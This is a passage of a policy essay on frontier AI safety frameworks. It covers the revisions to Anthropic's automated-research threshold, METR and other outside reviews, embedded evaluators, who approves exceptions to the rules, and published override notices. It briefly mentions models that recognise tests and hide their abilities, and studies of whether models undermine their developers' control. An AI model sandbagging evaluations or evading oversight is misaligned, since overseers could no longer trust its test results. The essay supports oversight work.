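That was a sensible precaution, but it didn't make the "no" any easier to check. METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 in this area was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, partly because the staff survey was small and badly framed. METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

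Anthropic then revised the threshold repeatedly. In April it clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the actual pace stayed constant or slowed, because the AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May it had also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat it had in mind more closely.

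Under the July text, a developer can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its progress could accelerate dramatically. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

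Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9×. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate means achieving 9 × 9 = 81× in one year.

The two readings that Anthropic separated in April may differ greatly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from extra computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speedup in labour must be the square of that, about four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough final figure is ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve.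 Anthropic would clearly have met a threshold that required only a doubling of researchers' productivity, while the actual threshold was still in dispute.

Whether the models had crossed the threshold was in dispute. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet". The July revision had taken effect only a week before 15 July. Anthropic published its reasons for the revision, and there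 is no evidence that it made the change to avoid a finding, but a rule against applying new definitions to models already under assessment would have removed any suspicion.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's wider study of Anthropic's research, also published in November, estimated the rate of progress at about twice the earlier one, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. The estimate is so close to the cutoff of 2 that the result of a rule based on it would depend on the second decimal place, while under a rule based on the upper bound, the threshold would count as crossed. Anthropic's policy contains neither rule. Mowshowitz also notes that including recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a developer registering a plan would have to specify which models count. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this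 study, concluded from the findings and the policy that the threshold had apparently been crossed.

Anthropic soon came to a similar conclusion on different grounds. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment the next day, which Zinner quotes, it said it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.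 The determination became more widely known when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had triggered part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed that report in Sweden.

Allowing expectations to count makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has happened. But the policy doesn't say how confident the company must be, and outsiders can't see the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could publish a hash of its forecasts now and reveal the forecasts themselves in a year or two, when they would be of little use to competitors and everyone could see how accurate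 they were.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The timing alone doesn't show that the threshold caused the pause. Under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to security projects, closer monitoring and outside review. A delay is required only in certain competitive situations, such as a clear lead over other developers.

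### When tests go stale

Anthropic objected in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance made little sense. The problem has since grown. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by that month, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be informative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. A test that a developer registered in January might therefore be useless by summer.

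A developer could replace a test by lodging a dated amendment that gives the new test, the reason for the change and the first model it applies to. It would have to lodge the amendment before it had any results from that model. Medical researchers also amend their plans, and the registry keeps the old entries. Frequent amendments weaken the arrangement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research had three wordings in less than five months, and a test that changes that often gives outsiders little stable basis for judging the developer, though they could at least see how often it changed.

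If a developer has no replacement test ready, its plan could say that the threshold counts as crossed whenever the current test fails to discriminate, and define that failure in advance. For a benchmark, failure might be any score above 90%. For the trial with 80 people, it might be an interval that contains both zero and the threshold, as the actual interval did. This default gives developers a strong reason to keep their tests able to discriminate. Like the default for a missed deadline, it would treat some harmless models as dangerous, and if every test saturated at once, a developer would have to treat all its models that way or abandon the rule. The default is therefore easier to accept when the consequence is extra security or outside review than when it is a complete halt. OpenAI used much the same reasoning when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

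Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Registration doesn't solve this problem, and sealing the tasks helps only a little. A model can't have trained on unpublished tasks, but it may still notice that a situation looks artificial. The developer can, however, decide beforehand how to treat signs that a model has recognised a test. A low score is misleading if the model hid its abilities, but a high score still shows that it can do the task. The plan could therefore say that a low score doesn't count as clearance if the model mentions being tested in more than a stated share of its attempts. This rule would miss a model that recognised tests without saying so.

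Anthropic also objected that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger requires. Its first policy included an example of the second problem, a rule requiring stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had set, didn't justify those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation. Keeping the original rule would have taken money and time for little safety. A dated amendment also handles this case, provided the developer loosens the rule before a model triggers it.

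For emerging risks, the developer can rely on a general duty to stop, like the one in the rewritten clause, which it can act on without advance notice. Medical researchers likewise report unexpected side effects that they never planned to measure, and this is not considered a breach of their protocol.

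## Who should have to agree before a developer makes an exception?

Suppose a developer's new model crosses its threshold for hacking ability, and the safeguards its framework requires won't be ready for six weeks. Twenty hospitals want the model now, to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The developer's executives could grant an exception for those hospitals alone. That might be the right decision, but the executives also want the launch, and they will have heard the case for the exception mainly from colleagues who want the launch too.

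A framework can require someone else to agree before a developer makes an exception. The strict version requires approval from outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps toward this, though neither has announced that an outside reviewer can block a release.

### Escape clauses without a judge

Early drafters gave more thought to when an exception would be justified than to who should decide that. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that invoked the exception because its rivals were less careful had to warn its employees, its board and state authorities, but none of them had to agree. The warning might prompt a director to object or an official to call, but the developer could carry on in the meantime.

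In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened its own escape clause, which it had put in a footnote. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it might do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that using this clause would have given the company a perverse incentive to claim that its own release added little risk, even if it added a lot.

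Anthropic now calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis. It claims that the company's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then inform the board and the trust. This procedure improves on the old footnote because it names the two bodies that must approve, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the same revision.

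### Seven possible approvers

Typical arrangements look like this, in rough order of distance from management:

| Approver | What it sees | Who chooses and pays it | How fast it can act | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Everything | The board chooses; the company pays | Hours | Stops the exception until the executive reconsiders |
| Safety officer | Nearly everything about the model | Usually the chief executive chooses; the company pays | Hours or days | Stops it unless the chief executive overrules |
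| Board | What management provides or the board demands | Whoever elects the directors; the company pays | Days or weeks | Stops it, and the board can dismiss an executive who goes ahead |
| Trust | What management provides, plus any review it requests | Often the existing trustees | Weeks | Stops it if the framework requires the trust's consent |
| Outside reviewer who advises | What the contract allows | Usually the developer chooses; fees or donations pay | Weeks or months | Nothing directly, but the reviewer may publish an objection |
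| Outside reviewer who can block | What the contract allows | Preferably someone other than management | Days if already on site | Stops it for as long as the contract holds |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | The government chooses; taxes or industry fees pay | Often months | Stops it, with legal penalties |

An outside reviewer is independent of management but can't block an exception if the role is only advisory. A board can block almost any exception, although most of its information comes from management.

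The nearest alternative to the chief executive as an approver is a safety officer, who often has too many roles. At Anthropic, the same officer approves deployments, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. Anthropic has reduced the conflict in that last role by letting staff also report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by sending reports about the officer's own conduct to at least one board member. An officer's refusal has some value even if the chief executive can overrule it, because the chief executive then has to reject the considered view of the person whose job is safety.

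Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a small burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable, though they don't specify the level. Because their rule covers ordinary releases as well as exceptions, management couldn't bypass the board by interpreting the framework to mean that no exception was needed. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI read the disputed clause as not requiring the missing protection, so there was no exception to approve. Whoever has to approve exceptions should therefore also decide whether a release needs one.

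### Consent and the power to stop

OpenAI says its first framework set up an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations for the company's leadership to decide on. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors rather than managers, sits above both. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own rules would permit it. The committee is now part of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under those terms, its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and attends meetings of the company's board only as an observer.

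On paper, the committee has more power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can stop any model for safety reasons. But if it fails to act because it is busy, badly informed or divided, the release goes ahead, whereas a requirement for its consent would hold the release back. Outsiders also can't tell how often the committee intervenes. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

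Anthropic's trustees have to consent only when marginal risk analysis played a "major role", and the company decides whether it did. The trustees also approve a Risk Report rather than a model's release. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so the report may cover models that customers are already using when the trustees vote. Anthropic hasn't specified in its policy what it would do if the trustees refused, such as withdraw a model or rewrite the report.

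Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. But when Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This rule is a safeguard against a rogue trust, but it also limits how long the trustees could resist determined owners.

A second approver also adds less protection because the board and the trustees both read the same Risk Report by the same staff. Suppose that each body would wrongly approve one in five bad exceptions. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But an error in the report could mislead both at once, and they might then still approve close to one in five, while the second approval would still add delay. Requiring both approvals would also block more good exceptions.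 If each body independently refused one in ten good exceptions, at least one of them would refuse 19% (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

The trustees need information from someone other than management. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since April 2026, lets them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This power may be more useful than their vote, because they can use it whenever they have doubts and the rules would otherwise rarely require a review. Without a request from the trustees, Anthropic promises a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need.

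Under the first condition, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic determined that the threshold was met because of models it expected to build, but wrote that its newest model didn't meet it. On a literal reading, no existing model was highly capable, so the duty to commission a review didn't apply. Anthropic does promise outside review at this threshold in the policy's table of planned measures, but notes in a footnote that the table only summarizes commitments made elsewhere.

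The trustees can also vote before they have read the review, because Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the vote and may require this later. In the hospital case, a review on this schedule could take 37 of the 42 days for which the developer wanted its exception.

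### Reviewers who advise

Two proposals would give outsiders a regular role without a veto. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own framework. They set out minimal to comprehensive options for who does the review, what the reviewer sees, how much becomes public and how the findings affect later decisions. The drawbacks they list include leaks, cost and damage to the company's reputation, which they think practices from other industries could reduce.

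Anthropic already commissions a limited review of this kind about once a year. It covers the policy's main procedural commitments but does not assess whether the decisions were good. Such a review can catch an exception made without the required approval, but the company would still pass if the right two executives had approved a reckless one.

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The level matters for exceptions because an auditor who visits once a year will usually learn of a six-week exception after it has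 ended.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, are now the closest thing to continuous auditing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to giving evaluators access like an employee's so they could verify that it kept its safety commitments. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR staff such access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

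METR had already been working inside Anthropic under broader redaction terms. In August it began studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge that evidence for themselves.

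When a committee of British MPs tried to find out more, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to give it the full report, saying the information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access in September, but the company's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with four organizations, each with a set scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest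 run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth organization, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This restriction would be a problem in a dispute about an exception, because the best evidence that managers had pressured the safety team might well come from informal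 conversations with its members.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. Researchers who spoke to the broadcaster NPR agreed, according to its *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Apollo itself was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concerns that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasises the right to explain such limits in public, and that right at least let outsiders learn of the problem while the pilot was still running.

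Evaluators who are already on site could assess the request about the hospitals within days and raise objections before the release, when the plan is still easy to change. But no terms the companies have announced would let them delay the release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is indeed generous to Anthropic, since bank supervisors work for the government, which can order a bank to stop. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check at all, because an evaluator who can publish an unwelcome conclusion can still discourage the company from making an exception.

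### How aviation handles the same request

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had a procedure for granting exceptions to its safety rules. A manufacturer or airline files a petition, normally at least 120 days before it needs the answer. The applicant names the rule, explains why it wants relief and argues that an exemption would benefit the public. It must also show that the exemption wouldn't reduce safety, or that other measures would keep people just as safe as the rule does.

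The agency usually publishes a summary in the government's official journal and gives the public about 20 days to comment. It then grants or denies the petition in writing. A grant often comes with conditions and an end date. A petitioner who is denied has 60 days to ask the agency to reconsider.

Boeing used this procedure in 2023 for its 737 MAX 7. If pilots left the engines' anti-ice system on for too long in dry air, it could overheat the engine inlets, and parts might break off. Boeing had no permanent fix yet, so it petitioned the FAA to certify the aircraft anyway and rely on pilots to switch the system off in the meantime. Because the petition was public, a pilots' union and US Senator Tammy Duckworth could object to it. In January 2024, a panel blew off a different 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing withdrew its petition before the end of the month. The accident had nothing to do with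 the anti-ice system, and the political pressure that followed probably mattered more than the comments on the petition, but the petition had already given critics a specific request to oppose.

A developer could copy much of this without any new law. The team that wants the exception would carry the burden of proof and have to offer substitute safeguards. In the hospital case, it might propose to vet each user, log every session and let the model examine only the hospital's own network. The approver would then have to judge only whether those measures protect the public as well as the missing safeguards would, rather than whether the release is a good idea.

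The FAA's 120-day notice period would be too long here, because the safeguards would be ready well before the agency answered. Public comment would also be difficult if the petition had to describe a weakness that attackers could use, although a summary could leave out those details. And a reviewer chosen by an AI developer would lack the FAA's legal power to enforce a refusal.

### What review costs, and who could do it

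The most concrete objection developers can raise is delay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews, or about 27 weeks of work for one person. The six METR staff now at Anthropic would need more than four weeks to do the same amount of work, even if they did nothing else.

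Reviewing a single exception should take far less time. The reviewer would examine one model, one group of users and one set of substitute safeguards, and could rely on tests that the developer had registered in advance. Most of the delay also comes from bringing in a new reviewer, who has to sign agreements, get access and learn the company's systems. An embedded reviewer has already done this, so a developer that wants quick answers has a reason to give evaluators access before it needs an exception.

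Reviewers can also leak secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still reports two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk depends on what the reviewer needs to see. Anthropic guarded the evidence on its research speed closely because rivals could have copied its methods. To judge an exception for hospitals, a reviewer mainly needs test results and a description of the safeguards, which are less useful to a competitor, though still useful to an attacker.

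Capture is harder to deal with. A reviewer who depends on the company, or likes the people there, may approve too much. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers cannot have family members, partners or housemates there. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models for its work. But Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

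Commercial reviewers have other conflicts. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in seeing models reach the market. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Even so, an assessor has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

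Government approvers can also rely too heavily on the company they oversee. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. Congressional investigators later found that some of those employees had failed to tell the agency about safety concerns.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right job for evaluators yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. The same doubt applies to external sign-off. A reviewer can meaningfully block a departure from a rule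 that sets a score and a deadline, but if the rule only calls for "adequate" safeguards, the reviewer has no firm standard to enforce and can only offer another opinion.

Objections have to be published before the exception ends, though. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but if an exception lasts six weeks, outsiders might hear of an objection only once the exception is over.

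There are also too few qualified reviewers. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but both Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on it. If one small organization reviews every leading developer, a mistake in its methods could affect every review. Williams and Freund reply that companies could do more to increase the supply of reviewers, since a firm promise to use outside reviewers would give new organizations a reason to form.

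These shortages are a good reason to save the veto for exceptions, which should be rare, and to leave ordinary releases to the board. A clause on those lines might read as follows, again with figures chosen only for illustration:

> We will not depart from a requirement of this framework unless our board and an outside reviewer have both approved the exception in writing. Our independent directors will choose the reviewer for a fixed three-year term that management may not shorten. The reviewer will see everything the Chief Safety Officer sees. The team requesting the exception must show that substitute safeguards will protect the public as well as the missing ones would. The reviewer will answer within ten working days, and we will treat silence as a refusal. Each exception will apply to named users and will end after 60 days. If our safety staff and our management disagree about whether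 a release needs an exception, the reviewer will decide. If waiting would put lives at risk, the board alone may approve an exception for up to seven days, but only once for any model.

Treating silence as a refusal gives the developer a reason to pay for enough reviewers and to answer their questions quickly. But an overworked reviewer could then block something useful without deciding to. The emergency power limits that harm but is open to abuse, because a company under competitive pressure can persuade itself that almost any delay is dangerous, so the board may use it only once per model. If attackers were already inside some of the twenty hospitals, the board could release the model to those hospitals that day, while the reviewer considered the request for all twenty.

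## What should a developer publish when it overrides its own rules?

A developer whose framework requires an outside reviewer's approval can still release a model after the reviewer refuses. Wording alone can't prevent such an override, so the usual proposal is to require the developer to publish a notice of what it did and why. This is based on "comply or explain", a principle from the codes on how listed companies should run their boards.

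### Comply or explain

Under Britain's Combined Code of 1998, a company was supposed to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, fill at least a third of its board with non-executive directors, and keep executives' notice periods to a year or less. It could depart from any of these provisions if it explained why in its annual report. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) prefer to call this approach "apply or explain", because a company that explains a departure has also followed the code. It was up to shareholders to judge the explanations.

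The main argument for the approach is that people will accept a stricter rule if they have an honest way out of it. Win Bischoff, chairman of the regulator responsible for the code, said it had allowed "more demanding standards than can be done through hard rules" (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). In 2014, 94% of companies met all of its provisions, or all but one or two. An AI developer might likewise agree to a lower danger threshold if it knew it could publicly depart from the rule when the rule turned out to be wrong.

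The comparison is imperfect. British companies explain departures from a code that other people wrote, while a developer wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against its directors, but most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no vote in the company that developed it. An override notice therefore has to be useful to people who have some influence over the developer, mainly employees, large customers and officials.

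### A sample notice

Suppose a company called Corvane has promised not to release any model until outside testers have finished checking its safeguards. Users discover a trick that gets its current model, C4, to help with biological weapons. A new version, C4.1, blocks the trick in most cases, but the testers need three more weeks. The chief executive releases C4.1 anyway.

> **Override notice no. 2, published 5 March.** On 4 March we replaced C4 with C4.1 for all existing customers. This overrode Section 4.2, which says, "We will not release a model until outside testers have finished testing its safeguards." The outside tests will finish on about 25 March. The chief executive made the decision on 3 March, after the outside reviewer had refused to approve the release. We replaced C4 because a method now circulating online defeats its safeguards. We could have withdrawn C4 and offered no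 replacement until the tests were finished, but 300 hospitals use it every day. In our own tests, the method worked on 41 of 50 forbidden requests with C4 and on 2 of 50 with C4.1. We have not tested C4.1 against other new methods. As substitute safeguards, we will accept no new customers for C4.1, and staff will review every conversation that our biology filter flags within an hour of the flag. The head of safeguards testing objected and would have kept the service running only for the hospitals. The override ends on 28 March. If C4.1 has not passed the outside tests by then, we will withdraw it and will not bring back C4. We are withholding a description of the method. The outside testers have read it and agree that publishing it would help attackers.

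Corvane quotes the clause in full, so readers don't have to rely on a paraphrase. It also names the option it rejected, which matters because the flaw in C4 justifies only withdrawing C4. The justification for releasing an untested replacement is that hospitals needed it, and a reader can ask, as the head of testing did, why everyone else needed it too.

Readers learn more from the test counts than they would from a percentage. Corvane could have written that C4.1 blocks the method 96% of the time, but with only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 14%.

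A company will be most tempted to leave out the dissent, so objectors should be able to write their own entry, anonymously if they prefer. The serial number on each notice keeps anyone from quietly skipping one and lets readers see how often the company overrides its rules.

No researcher or watchdog group seems to have asked for a notice with all these parts. METR's 2023 proposal comes closest, but it covered only the danger from less careful rivals and didn't require a public notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the stricter demand that developers honour their thresholds even in cases they think "should not count", and accept some real drawbacks in doing so. He would still let them loosen a rule on good evidence.

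Mowshowitz also expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. That would leave a serious gap in any duty to publish override notices, because a developer that reinterprets a clause can say it has no override to report. OpenAI took that position on GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty should also apply when the developer's safety staff or outside reviewer believes the developer is breaking a clause and management disagrees. The notice would then give both readings of the clause.

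### What developers already publish

Anthropic published the nearest thing to a set of override notices in October 2024, when it listed its shortfalls after a year under its first policy. The list included late evaluations, replaced placeholder tasks and missing elicitation techniques. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to provide a promised safety margin. The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model trained with six times as much effective compute as the one tested would still fall short of the danger level. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict this with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

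Anthropic's list was a candid account of small failures that outsiders could hardly have found. For each one, Anthropic described the requirement, what had happened and why it thought the risk was minimal. It didn't say who had decided to go ahead or whether anyone had objected. It published all four together, on the day a new policy took effect. In three of the four cases, its response included changing the policy's text. It lengthened the testing interval, removed an ambiguity about the tasks and added a note about the margin. These changes may have been sensible, but a notice at the time of each departure would have let outsiders comment while the old rule still applied.

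OpenAI has a clause for one particular situation, in which a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
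- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Using it would technically be an exception, since the framework allows it. The conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, another one may add little to the risk, and if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the third condition with very modest ones. A single sentence on its website might count as public acknowledgement. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "first" take these steps, which suggests that the public would hear before the safeguards changed, but the framework itself doesn't specify when the acknowledgement must come.

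The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement that Astra had met the threshold, still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are much longer and cover the company's models as a whole. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must describe each threat, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it relies on marginal risk analysis, it must also compare itself with its competitors and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Each report should cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the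 previous one, including temporary departures. Because the reports come out every three to six months, readers may learn of a departure long after it has ended.

The same policy has a rule for breaches that employees report. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will" promptly notify the board and "may" provide public notice. Changing that "may" to "will" and adding a deadline would create much of a rule for override notices.

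The reasons in the first Risk Report, from February 2026, were general. Anthropic rated the risks as low or very low and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as safety research and advising policymakers. But nearly all of the examples it gave would support almost any decision to continue, whatever the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it might have to rely more on this part of the argument if risks rose.

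### Do explanations discipline anyone?

The British experience suggests that many companies explain their departures from the code badly and that few readers notice. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large listed firms, between 1998 and 2004. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the code and found 1,576 departures.

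In 17% of these cases, the company gave no explanation, although the code required one. Most of the explanations given were too general to be informative. Reuters, for example, had not named a senior independent director because it considered one "to be unnecessary at present". In about 20% of cases, the company gave a specific, verifiable reason. BBA explained that three of its non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that it wanted the board to settle before choosing one of them. The researchers didn't judge whether such reasons were good, so the share with good reasons may be smaller.

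Average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period. Having to explain departures may have pushed companies to comply, but the study had no comparison group without the rule, so it can't separate this effect from general pressure on companies to improve their boards.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations had share returns about 5% a year higher than those with vague explanations or none. The gap exceeded 12% after they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the market was overlooking useful information. Investors who read the explanations closely would have sold shares in companies that explained poorly early on, making the later gap smaller. But the researchers did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares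 to keep rising, so the size of the gap is doubtful.

The supermarket chain Morrison is an example of this inattention. It departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself poorly or not at all, and its shareholders apparently didn't mind while profits were good. After a takeover in 2004, it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Shareholders pressed for change only after these warnings, and Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

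Waiting for bad results is a poor way to police catastrophic risk, so somebody has to read override notices when they appear and be able to respond. In 2015 the British regulator decided to scrutinise companies' explanations itself, and an AI developer could give a similar job to the outside firm that reviews its compliance each year. The study also suggests a way to decide which rules should allow overrides. Where companies stayed silent more often than they gave specific reasons, the researchers thought little would be lost by making the provision compulsory. Similarly, developers could give up the option to override a clause if they never find a good reason to use it.

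### Security, candour and boilerplate

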